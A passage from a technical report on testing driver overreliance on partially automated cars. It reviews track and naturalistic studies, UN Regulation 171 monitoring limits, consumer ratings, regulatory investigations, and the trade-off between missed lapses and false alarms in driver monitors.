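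Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, offer an explanation based on prediction. As a car approaches an object, the object's image grows in the driver's eye, an effect called looming. Drivers who are steering and braking themselves act when they see more looming than they expected. Drivers who expect the car to brake tolerate more looming, because for a while the scene looks the same as it would if the car were about to respond. By the time it is clear that the car won't brake, they are already close to the object. The theory is plausible, but their experiment did not test it directly.

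### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

That experiment is the best evidence that drivers can look at the road without supervising. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested 106 drivers in three studies on a test track. Pipkorn and colleagues later reviewed video of 76 of those drivers, from two of the studies, moment by moment.

Each of the 76 drivers sat at the wheel of a Volvo that appeared to steer and control its own speed, with a safety driver in the back seat. For half an hour the car followed another one at up to 70 km/h without incident. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing an inflatable car or a garbage bag three seconds, or about 60 metres, ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor warned the driver. Drivers could have seen the object earlier, from a crest eleven seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then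 hid it again.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the final two seconds. A third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and about half never began to steer. The researchers had told all the drivers beforehand to supervise continuously and had warned them that the system might not handle objects in the lane. Sixty of the drivers had also had classroom training. Yet 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

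So a manufacturer has a weak case if it offers instructions as the safeguard against overreliance. UNECE concedes that neither its regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers understand the materials they receive.

People who cite the study tend to leave out its limits. All 76 drivers used the automation, so the study did not measure how many would have hit the bag while driving themselves. At 70 km/h with three seconds to react, probably few would have, but that is a guess. The event was also a declared limitation of the system, which Pipkorn and colleagues distinguish from a *silent failure*, where the system stops working as intended without any sign. A declared limitation tests whether drivers have understood what they were told, while a silent failure tests whether they are watching for things nobody could have told them about. A test report should state which of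 the two the drivers faced.

### What the common measures miss

**Glances.** Cameras can record how often and for how long drivers look away from the road. Long glances are dangerous in any car. Looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. *Rinse and repeat* (2024), by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, cites field studies in which drivers spent more time looking down or inside the car when they used partial automation. One of these, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021) by Alberto Morando and colleagues, studied Tesla drivers.

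On the Swedish track, nearly every driver would have passed a check of their glances in the last seconds. Glances over the preceding half hour were more informative, since 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the drive. Drivers who stared unusually fixedly at the centre of the road were also more likely to crash. A gaze measure therefore needs to cover a long stretch of driving, and more time looking at the road is not always better. UNECE says that current driver monitoring cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement.

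Of the 30 drivers on the track who had to keep their hands on the wheel, 9 crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26%). The requirement did not make drivers steer sooner either. Other experiments did find a benefit. Pipkorn and colleagues cite one in which making inattentive drivers hold the wheel improved their response when the car drifted out of its lane, and recent simulator work has found that drivers react faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel. The kind of event may explain the difference, since drivers holding the wheel can immediately feel a wrong steering movement but not an obstacle ahead, such as a garbage bag. Hand contact is therefore worth measuring where the likely failure is a steering fault, but it is a poor sign of whether the driver understands the system.

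Analysts can code video for secondary tasks such as phone use, eating, grooming and touchscreen work. This identifies behaviour that a gaze tracker would record only as "looking down". It misses daydreaming, and it counts harmless actions, such as sipping water or pressing a button on the steering wheel, along with dangerous ones. Police reports can't replace video because they undercount phone use. IIHS compared them with data from safe-driving phone apps and found that phones were in use within 30 seconds of impact in 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes. The police had recorded phone use in less than 1% of the same crashes. A manufacturer's claim that few crashes with its system involved distraction therefore deserves little weight if it is based on police reports.

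**Questionnaires about trust and attention.** After the staged event, the drivers on the Swedish track rated on a seven-point scale how far they had trusted the car to handle it. Pipkorn and colleagues sorted them into 46 with high trust, 4 in the middle and 26 with low trust. All 21 crashes fell in the high-trust group. High-trust drivers also steered about 0.8 seconds later than low-trust drivers, which is about 16 metres at that speed. But the rating cannot identify who will crash, because more than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the object. The drivers also gave their ratings after they knew how the event had ended, and someone who has just hit a balloon car without intervening has a reason to say that they trusted the automation. Pipkorn and colleagues rightly treat the link as an association.

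People also overstate how attentive they are. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, an online survey, respondents reported monitoring their car's performance most of the time. This does not fit well with what cameras and crash investigators have recorded.

A better questionnaire asks factual questions about what the car can do, such as whether it will brake for a vehicle that was already stationary when the sensors first detected it, or slow down for roadworks. The annexes to UN Regulation 171 include a declaration of system capability, which can serve as the answer key. The assessor then counts how often drivers credit the car with an ability it lacks and how often they deny it one it has. This gets closer to calibration in Lee and See's sense than asking people to rate their trust in the car from one to seven. But it measures only belief, and a driver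 who answers every question correctly at a desk may still wait for the car to brake in a situation it can't handle.

Fernández Llorca and Gómez connect overreliance with a weakened sense of agency, the feeling of being in control. Several studies have found that this feeling declines as automation increases, and link the decline to drivers disengaging from the task. Besides questionnaires, Fernández Llorca and Gómez describe two indirect ways to measure it. The first uses *sensory attenuation*, in which a sound or touch feels weaker to people when they cause it themselves. The second uses *intentional binding*, in which people judge the time between an action and its effect. The interval seems shorter to people who feel they caused the effect than to those who don't. In a car, a tester might have drivers confirm a lane change with the indicator stalk and then estimate how long the car took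 to begin it.

Both methods suit the laboratory better than the road. Sensory attenuation doesn't work well with continuous actions such as steering, and intentional binding is noisy. Attempts to measure the sense of agency from brain signals have had limited use so far. The larger problem is that a weak sense of agency isn't the same as overreliance. A passenger in a driverless taxi may feel no control and still be relying on the car as intended.

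**Response to a staged failure.** The tester creates a situation that the car will not handle and records whether the driver does. This is the only measure on the list that directly observes whether a failure goes uncorrected. However, it is expensive, works properly only once per person, and shows only whether each driver intervened. The cheaper measures can help explain why a driver didn't. For example, a driver who doesn't respond to an obstacle because she is looking at her phone is distracted, while one who is looking at the obstacle and later says she expected the car to brake was wrong about what the system would do.

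### How behaviour changes over weeks

Drivers need time to become complacent, but most experiments last an hour or two, so IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have lent people cars for a month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports on the first such trial, which used a Volvo system called Pilot Assist that steers and holds speed. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

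That trial had only ten drivers. Reagan and colleagues reanalysed its data and added two more groups, for a total of 29 people in the Boston area. Analysts coded nearly 139 hours of video from limited-access roads. The table shows the share of time that drivers spent on visual-manual tasks, such as texting or eating, and the hours of Pilot Assist driving on which the later figure is based.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist hours, weeks 3–4 |
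|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, drivers in groups A and B were busy with other things less often when Pilot Assist was on than when they drove themselves. Over the next two weeks, the frequency with Pilot Assist on more than tripled in both groups. An assessor who had stopped after the first two weeks would have concluded that the system made people more careful.

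The study's evidence is weaker than its headline finding suggests, though. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving, and group A's later difference from manual driving could be due to chance (odds ratio 1.21, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.76). The "12 times" figure for hands-off driving also looks smaller as a share of driving time. In the reanalysis, group A had both hands off for 6.2% of its later Pilot Assist time, against 0.6% of its manual driving, while group B almost never let go of the wheel.

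Group C doesn't fit the pattern of slow adaptation, because its drivers were distracted when using Pilot Assist from the start. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that drivers may change sooner if they drive a lot on roads where the system works well. That could be right, but Volvo's dealers had also updated the software between groups, and group C's training emphasized the system's benefits, whereas the earlier training had emphasized its limits. The study design cannot separate these causes. The difference in training is the most interesting one for an assessor, since a salesperson is more likely to emphasize the benefits.

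*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) combined road experiments, everyday driving and surveys. In the first session, people new to Level 2 automation paid more attention to their surroundings with the system on than off. After six to eight weeks, they paid less attention under automation on simpler stretches of highway. Brain recordings from the same drivers showed no sign of lower workload or engagement, so researchers using only those recordings would have missed the change.

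The other study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025), followed 14 people who had never used partial automation through a month with a Tesla Model 3 to see how they adapted to Autopilot's attention reminders. IIHS reports 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. The longer people used the system, the sooner they took their hands off again after an alert stopped, according to the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. About half of the alerts came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so the number of warnings does not measure how often people drove hands-off. If warnings become less frequent over time, drivers may have become more attentive, or they may have learnt what satisfies the sensor. Tests of driver monitoring address whether better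 alarms and lockouts can counter overreliance.

### Hands-off systems and city streets

Most of this evidence concerns motorways and systems meant to be used with a hand on the wheel, and both conditions are becoming less typical. GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) reports nearly 750,000 vehicles on the road with the company's hands-free system. Ford's customers drove 88% more hands-free miles in 2025 than the year before, according to Ford data reported by Kelley Blue Book.

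Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, tested city driving in a simulator. Forty-eight drivers each made four trips at 30 mph, two driving manually and two with a hands-off system. Each trip included three hazards that developed, such as a pedestrian stepping out, and three that did not. Drivers noticed the hazards about equally early in both conditions, but acted on them 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later with automation. A car at 30 mph travels about 13 metres in a second. When driving manually, they had often begun to brake or steer before the hazard developed, and they were also more likely to react to pedestrians who stayed on the kerb.

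This delay is equally dangerous for the pedestrian whatever its cause, but it may not be overreliance. The researchers had told the drivers that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard, and if the drivers believed this, they weren't waiting for the car to brake. The delay may come from having hands and feet away from the controls, or from a habit of watching instead of acting. Any test that infers overreliance from slow reactions has this problem. An easy way to reduce it is to ask drivers right after the event what they had expected the car to do.

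The largest recent set of road data has a limitation that more data of the same kind would not fix. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in cities and on faster roads. About two-thirds involved the carmaker's own system and the rest openpilot, a system that owners install themselves. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver started to act before the system switched off. Takeovers were also more likely when the car closed in on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted. Both results suggest that the drivers were paying attention and stepped in when the car's driving stopped looking right.

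The recordings contain only interventions that happened. If a driver should have braked but didn't, and no crash followed, there was no takeover to record. There was also no camera on the driver's eyes. Data like these can describe how people intervene, but not what share of the necessary interventions they missed. For the same reason, a manufacturer can't prove good supervision by presenting a large number of successful takeovers.

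*Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) has a similar weakness despite its scale. Over 14 months, 27 drivers covered 354,768 miles with a prototype Level 2 system switched on, and they were highly responsive to its attention reminders. Their responsiveness doesn't show whether they would have intervened when needed. In Sweden, reminders also kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 28% still hit the object.

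### A worked example

Suppose an assessor randomly assigns 80 drivers to two groups of 40. One group drives with the assistance on, and the other drives the same car by hand. Late in the drive, every driver comes upon the same stationary dummy car, which the assistance does not brake for. The assessor decides in advance that a driver has missed it if the car touches the dummy or the safety driver has to intervene. In this invented example, 12 of the 40 assisted drivers (30%) and 2 of the 40 manual drivers (5%) miss it.

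The difference is 25 percentage points. Its standard error comes from the two proportions and the group sizes:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 40) ≈ 0.080

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 16 points, to either side, so it runs from roughly 9 to 41 points. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for counts as small as two, gives 8 to 41. The assistance very probably made drivers miss more, but the data fit a modest effect about as well as a large one, so an honest report gives the whole interval.

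Without the manual group, the assessor would know that 30% of assisted drivers hit the dummy, but not whether the assistance was the cause. The dummy might have stood so close behind a bend that anyone would have hit it. If 10 of the 40 manual drivers had also hit it, the difference would have been 5 points, with an interval from about −15 to 25, and the bend would have been the more likely explanation. Random assignment also helps separate the effect of the assistance from that of the road. In the month-long trials, drivers chose when to switch the system on, and they may have chosen easy roads where they would have picked up a sandwich anyway.

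The 25 points are still not a pure measure of overreliance, because they include slow physical reactions and distraction. The assessor should review each of the 12 misses using the gaze recording and an interview with the driver. If nine of these drivers were watching the dummy and expected the car to stop, the design has given them a false belief about the car. If nine were on their phones, the assessor should then check whether the assisted group used phones more than the manual group did.

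The example also covers only a first drive. Drivers like those in groups A and B in Boston might do well on that drive and badly four weeks later. Testing the same people again doesn't solve this, because they now expect a trick. Even the drivers in Lee and colleagues' simulator, who met a hazard about every minute, changed somewhat with repetition, spotting an oncoming car sooner and reacting less to a pedestrian who stayed on the kerb. A sounder design has four groups, two driving with assistance and two without. In each pair, one group meets the dummy on the first day and the other after a month of ordinary driving. The manual drivers need the month as well, because group C's distraction rose in manual driving too. With 40 drivers in each group, the study needs 160 people, which probably explains why such studies are rare.

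### Ethical limits on staged failures

A staged failure deceives the participant and could injure them, so it should be run in a simulator or on a closed track, with soft targets and a safety driver who can stop the car. On public roads, the assessor can observe what happens without intervening, but must not disable the brakes of a car with other people around it. An ethics committee should approve the plan, as the University of Leeds's did for Lee and colleagues' experiment.

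Fully informed consent is difficult because a driver who knows what is coming won't be surprised. Researchers usually tell participants that unexpected events may occur, let them stop at any time, and withhold the details until afterwards. The explanation should mention that many others failed too, because even briefly believing they have hit a parked car is unpleasant for participants. Believing they have hit a child is much worse, so scenes with pedestrians are better left to simulators. In month-long studies on real roads, the cameras may record someone falling asleep at 70 mph. The researchers need to agree before the first drive on how quickly someone will look at the video and what they will do in such a case.

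These limits also affect the results. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that their participants knew they were in a study, had a test leader in the back seat and saw no other traffic, and that more realism would bring more risk. It is hard to tell which way these conditions bias the results. People may watch the road more carefully than usual because they are being observed. They may also assume that a research team would never let them crash, and so rely on the car or the test leader in situations they would normally handle themselves.

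## Testing driver monitoring and its warnings

Most Level 2 cars monitor the driver to guard against overreliance. Sensors track the driver's hands, eyes or both, and the car gives a warning when attention seems to lapse. If the driver doesn't respond, the car eventually stops. An assessor has to test whether the sensors detect real lapses and whether the warnings get the driver to supervise again, or only to touch the wheel and glance at the road. Level 3 cars use similar sensors for a different task, checking that the fallback user can take over.

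### From sensor to warning

Cars detect hands on the wheel in two main ways. A torque sensor in the steering column registers the slight twist that a hand gives the wheel. It can miss a hand that rests on the wheel without pushing, which probably explains many of the alerts that drivers in the month-long Tesla trial received with a hand on the wheel. A capacitive sensor in the rim registers touch through a change in an electric field. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking.

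A cabin camera uses infrared lamps to light the driver's face so that it also works at night. Software finds the face in each image, measures the head angle and the position of the eyelids and pupils, and estimates a line of gaze. It then assigns that line to a zone, such as the windscreen, the centre screen or the footwell. A timer runs while the gaze is in a zone that does not count as the road, and the system warns the driver when the timer reaches its limit.

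Each step can fail separately, so each needs its own test. The two BlueCruise crashes involved failures at different steps. In Philadelphia the weak point was the zone, because the software could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one watching an object in the same line of sight. NTSB concluded that the driver could have used her phone in a distracting way without triggering an alert. In San Antonio the weak point was the timer, which restarted after a forward glance of 0.2 seconds. The module stored five readings a second, so 0.2 seconds is a single stored reading. One misread image could also restart the timer.

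Ford's warnings depend on where the driver is looking when the five seconds run out. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the car shows a message there and adds a chime three seconds later. If the driver is looking anywhere else off the road, the message and chime come at once. If the driver still does not look back at the road, the sound becomes continuous and a vibration starts. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph if it can detect the lane lines and no vehicle is ahead, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lines.

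The San Antonio driver responded promptly to both warnings in a partial record of his trip, which ends about five and a half minutes before the crash. Both were requests to put his hands on the wheel, and the car detected his hands within two seconds each time. Prompt responses to reminders are therefore poor evidence that a driver is supervising the car between them.

### The engagement rules in UN Regulation 171

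UNECE defines driver disengagement as the system's determination that the driver currently cannot perceive, plan or decide safely. However, the car has to measure physical signs of this, namely whether the driver's hands are off the wheel and whether their gaze or head points away from every area relevant to driving. The manufacturer specifies those areas but is not allowed to include the dashboard. UNECE concedes that monitoring cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement, so a car can meet every time limit in the regulation while its driver is daydreaming.

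The limits apply above 10 km/h. Under the original version, the car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after more than five seconds with hands off, or ten if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. If the hands stay off, it must add sound or vibration within another ten seconds. Warnings about the driver's eyes have up to four stages, and the last warning before the stop, the "direct control alert", instructs the driver to take over the steering immediately.

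The 01 series of amendments, which took effect on 26 September 2025 according to the United Nations (2025), lets cars drop the request for hands on motorways at up to 130 km/h. In exchange, it shortens the first limit for the eyes. The Official Journal of the European Union (2025) gives 5 seconds at speeds up to 60 km/h and 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h, with a straight line in between. For a speed v between those two, the limit in seconds is

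5 − 1.5 × (v − 60) / 70

The table adds up the latest permitted times from the moment the driver looks away and gives the distance a car covers in that time at 130 km/h. Manufacturers may warn sooner or skip stages.

| Stage | Original rules | 01 series, hands-off at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes-on request | 5 s (181 m) | 3.5 s (126 m) |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s (289 m) | 6.5 s (235 m) |
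| Direct control alert | 13 s (469 m) | 11.5 s (415 m) |
| Car begins a safe stop | 18 s (650 m) | 16.5 s (596 m) |

None of these limits would have produced a warning in the last seconds before the San Antonio crash. At the Ford's speed of about 120 km/h, the hands-off limit is 3.7 seconds, and the driver's looks at the centre screen lasted between 1 and 1.6 seconds. The regulation counts a forward look of at least 200 milliseconds as renewed attention, the same threshold that restarted Ford's timer. The 01 series also requires an immediate new request if a driver looks back at the road after an eyes-on request and then looks away again for at least one of the next two seconds. But this rule applies only after a first request, and the San Antonio driver got none in those seconds.

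The remaining clause sets no numerical limits. It requires the system to be designed to deal with several short looks away, and the manufacturer must document and explain to the approval authority how it does so. An assessor should ask for this document first. A good test is to repeat the San Antonio pattern in a simulator or on a closed track, alternating looks of 1 to 1.6 seconds at the centre screen with looks of 0.2 seconds at the road for at least half a minute. If no warning comes, the car has the same fault, even if it meets every numerical limit.

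Another new clause requires the car to issue an eyes-on request in hands-off mode when the driver's gaze has not shifted for a significant time. The manufacturer again chooses the length of time and has to justify it. The rule is consistent with the Swedish track experiment, where drivers who kept their gaze unusually fixed ahead were more likely to crash.

The lockout has also become stricter. The original rules required manufacturers to disable the system for the rest of the trip after a second safe stop at the latest. Under the 01 series, they must disable it for at least 30 minutes of driving after one safe stop, two direct control alerts for prolonged inattention, or three strengthened requests within half an hour. The manufacturer must also set a limit for repeated ordinary requests. The system has to ask the driver to read the instructions by the time he switches off the car, but this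 is a weak remedy, since instruction helped little on the Swedish track.

### Manoeuvres that the car starts

The 01 series also covers manoeuvres that the car begins without a command or confirmation, such as changing lanes to overtake. The original text suggested at least three seconds' notice where possible. Under the amended text, the system should aim to give drivers enough notice to understand the manoeuvre and the traffic around it, with less allowed if a collision is imminent. A lane change also needs a second signal, such as a sound, unless the car has established that the driver saw the first. Whether notice is long enough for understanding is harder to test than whether it lasts three seconds, but an assessor can stop the simulator just before the manoeuvre and ask drivers what the car is about to do and what is in the next lane.

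BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany, and possibly in the world, to get a hands-off system approved under Regulation 171, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). A further set of amendments, the 02 series, passed a vote in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. It cannot take effect until the usual six-month period for objections ends, so as of early December 2026 it is not yet in force. The amendments extend the rules to "highway-like" roads. Under a proposed definition summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171*, these roads have at least two lanes, a limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions and no level crossings or junctions. The definition does not require a ban on pedestrians and cyclists, so a driver whose hands are off the wheel may have to react to a cyclist.

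The minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* show that governments disagreed about how far to extend driver assistance. Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but said that allowing more hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving. China asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The task force's chair answered that each new series adds uses and does not correct safety defects. This explains the order of the work but doesn't provide the evidence China asked for.

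The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit in Brussels, disputes the premise of the rules. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), it argues that looking towards the road does not guarantee readiness to act, and that better systems make drivers less attentive. The track results strongly support the first point, since nearly every driver who hit the obstacle was looking ahead. ETSC also calls split-second rescue by a supervisor "a recipe for disaster", which goes beyond the evidence, because most drivers on that track avoided the obstacle. It further objects that Europe has no central agency that collects data on crashes with these systems and investigates them, which makes it hard to settle the argument with data.

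Two other new UN regulations cover warnings to drivers whether or not any assistance is on. No. 182, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, covers drowsiness, and No. 183, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, covers distraction. No. 183 builds on an EU rule that requires a car going faster than 50 km/h to warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds. The original Regulation 171 allows five seconds for a driver using assistance. Drivers look away because they reason that the car is keeping its lane, so the same reasoning is a weak defence of the longer limit.

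### What the consumer tests reward

With no binding US standard, NTSB points to two consumer programmes, Euro NCAP and IIHS, as having stricter tests. Neither can keep a car off the market, but manufacturers care about the grades they publish.

Euro NCAP, which European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support, began grading assisted driving in 2020. It scores how well the car assists and how well it keeps the driver engaged, each out of 100, and counts only the lower score, so a manufacturer cannot make up for weak engagement with more capable software. It then adds up to 100 points for safety backup, meaning what the car does in an emergency or when the driver stops responding. In 2020, Tesla's Model 3 got 87 for assistance, 36 for engagement and 95 for backup, so its total was 131 of 200, a "Moderate" grade. Averaging the first two scores would have given a total of about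 157.

Euro NCAP tests driver monitoring separately, and since January 2026 these tests have counted under "Safe Driving" in its reorganised star rating. The protocol introduced in 2023 covers single long looks away and also short ones that add up to ten seconds within any thirty, the kind of lapse that Ford's timer missed. The San Antonio driver's eyes were off the road for at least 4.6 of the last five seconds. At that rate, he would have reached the ten-second total after about eleven seconds, but the module stored only five, so nobody knows whether he had been doing this for that long.

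IIHS rates the whole set of safeguards. To get the top rating, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, and escalate quickly through several kinds of alert. If the driver does not respond, it must slow the car, call for help and then stay off for the rest of the drive. The driver must start or confirm every lane change. The system must not work with the seat belt unfastened or automatic emergency braking switched off, and it must not discourage the driver from steering along with it.

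In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings, which covered 14 systems. It rated none good, one acceptable (Lexus's Teammate), two marginal (those in the GMC Sierra and the Nissan Ariya) and 11 poor, including BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot. At least one system did well on each requirement, so the institute concluded that the fixes already existed and that some needed only a software update.

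These ratings do not always match the UN rules. For example, a car that starts its own lane changes may satisfy the 01 series but loses credit with IIHS. Both kinds of result also apply to one car with one version of its software, and they mainly measure what the car does. Neither programme checks whether the driver has got used to the alerts after a month, so an assessor should treat a high grade as evidence of design quality and still ask for data on drivers.

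### What enforcement found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after cars using it had hit stationary emergency vehicles. In 211 of the 956 crashes it reviewed, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. When the agency closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with few restrictions on where they could use Autopilot.

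These counts show that many drivers had time to act, which is what matters for a test of monitoring. They cannot be used to estimate how much Autopilot changed the risk of a crash, because there are no matching figures for miles driven or for similar drivers without it.

Tesla disagreed with the analysis but recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 for a software update. The update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on automatic steering away from motorways, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy worked. Updated cars had also crashed, and some parts of the remedy were reversible and took effect only if the owner opted in. Evidence that the update made drivers supervise better therefore has to come from the second inquiry or new tests, not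 from the recall itself.

The BlueCruise crashes led to two federal inquiries. NTSB finished its inquiry on 31 March 2026. In its press release, it calls for federal performance standards, crash data recording, monitoring that detects distraction better, and changes to BlueCruise that reduce speeding. In its final report, it also criticises Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking. Regulation 171 arguably rules this out, because it lets the assistance become active only when the car's other safety systems are working. NHTSA opened the second inquiry, which WardsAuto mentions, in April 2024. In January 2025 it raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that can end with the agency seeking a recall.

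Ford's cars do not transmit data on airbag deployment, so the company learned of the San Antonio crash only two weeks later, when staff read a post by the driver on an owners' forum. A manufacturer that says its monitoring has prevented crashes should first be able to explain how it learns when its cars crash.

### False alarms and missed lapses

Every monitor misses some lapses and raises some false alarms. *Sensitivity* is the share of real lapses that trigger an alarm, and *specificity* is the share of attentive periods that do not. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver is disengaged in 2% of the 360 ten-second windows in an hour of driving, or 7.2 windows. A monitor with 90% sensitivity catches about 6.5 of these. If its specificity is 98%, it also raises false alarms in 2% of the 352.8 attentive windows, or about 7.1.

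| Per hour of driving | 98% specificity | 99.8% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Missed lapses | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| False alarms | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 52% | 10% |

About half of the first monitor's alarms are false, even though a supplier can advertise it as 98% accurate with attentive drivers, because attentive windows are so much more common than lapses. If drivers are more attentive, and disengaged in only 0.2% of windows, the share of false alarms rises to 92%. Small error rates also add up over a large fleet. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford's customers have driven a billion hands-free miles. At an assumed 60 mph, that is nearly 17 million hours, during which even the second monitor would have raised about 12 million false alarms.

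To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur in fewer than 0.2% of attentive windows, a tester needs about 1,500 such windows with no false alarms, or a little over four hours of driving. Testing only one driver for four hours is not enough, because errors cluster by driver. An average of 0.7 false alarms an hour could mean that nine drivers get none and a tenth, whose glasses reflect the infrared light, gets seven an hour.

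The table also keeps sensitivity fixed, but in real designs it usually changes along with the false alarm rate. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to wait longer before warning, which makes the monitor miss short lapses. Both figures also depend on what the tester counts as a lapse. If a lapse is five unbroken seconds of looking away, Ford's monitor made no mistake in the last seconds before the San Antonio crash. The tester therefore needs to define lapses independently of the monitor's settings, for example by having people judge separate video without seeing the monitor's output.

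False alarms matter because people learn to respond less often to warnings that are often wrong. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true. If drivers did the same, those in the first car in the table would ignore about half of the warnings, including real ones. Some drivers also look for ways to defeat a monitor that annoys them, and others stop using the assistance.

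Designers can reply that an attention reminder is a special kind of alarm, because the driver only has to look up to answer it, and ignoring it brings a louder one and finally a stop. This probably keeps response rates high, and drivers in the 14-month test of a prototype were very responsive. But a driver may answer out of habit, with a quick look that silences the warning, without noticing what is on the road. A tester can check for this by placing something in the road scene shortly after a reminder and asking whether the driver noticed it.

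### Faces, glasses and light

A monitor may work well on average but badly for some people. Sunglasses can block infrared light, ordinary lenses can reflect it, low sun can wash out the image, and software may classify narrow eye openings as closed eyes. Skin colour is also a reasonable concern. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classified people in photographs as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

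Suppliers answer that these programs performed a different task in visible light, and that skin tones differ less under infrared. That is a good reason to expect smaller gaps, but it doesn't show how large they are. Euro NCAP asks that monitoring work across a range of skin tones, eye openings, eyewear and lighting, and that the car tell the driver when something like very dark sunglasses degrades it. NTSB's own examination of BlueCruise had one driver look at set points in a similar car, which can expose a fault but can't show which drivers it affects.

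Both kinds of error can be unfair. Missed lapses leave some drivers without the protection that others have. Repeated false alarms can lock a driver out of the system, because the 01 series requires a lockout after three strengthened requests in half an hour. Regulation 171 also forbids the assistance from starting if the car can't monitor the driver. That is the safe choice, but someone whose face the camera can't read has paid for a function that never works. An assessor should ask for sensitivity and specificity separately for each group and condition, along with the number of people behind each figure, because a result from three people is close to worthless however many hours they drove.

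### The camera as a witness

Drivers may object to a camera that films their faces on every trip, and they can reasonably ask who else could see the images. The usual reply is that the software needs each image only for an instant and can discard it inside the car. EU law requires this of drowsiness and distraction warning systems, which may not record continuously or keep more data than they need, and nobody may pass the data to third parties.

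BlueCruise keeps slightly more data. According to NTSB, its monitoring module saves data only when triggered by an event such as a crash or sudden braking. It then keeps gaze readings from five seconds before the event to one second after it, and a single photograph of the driver. The car also sends driving data to Ford, including alerts about hands and eyes. Drivers must agree to this before they first use BlueCruise, but owners can withdraw later without losing the function. Ford removes identities for its routine analysis but can still link data to an individual car for an investigation. Consent is not very free when drivers must give it to use something already in the car, so the right to withdraw later matters more than the initial consent.

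Strict deletion would also have hidden the fact that the software rated the San Antonio driver attentive while he looked at a screen, which only the stored readings revealed. Investigators needed help from Ford and its supplier to decrypt those readings, which covered five seconds, too short a period to test a rule that counts glances over thirty seconds. Storing thirty seconds of gaze zones in the car, without any image, would make that test possible and expose less of the driver than the photograph does.

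## Testing the handover of control to a human

When a Level 3 car reaches a limit, it issues a takeover request to its fallback user. The outcome is acceptable if the user resumes driving competently or the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. The worst outcome may be that the user grabs the wheel and switches the system off without knowing what the surrounding traffic is doing. A handover test therefore has to record how well people drive after taking over as well as how soon they respond.

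### A handover, second by second

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, has been the main rule for Level 3 cars under the 1958 Agreement since January 2021. It originally covered motorway driving at up to 60 km/h, and the limit rose to 130 km/h in January 2023.

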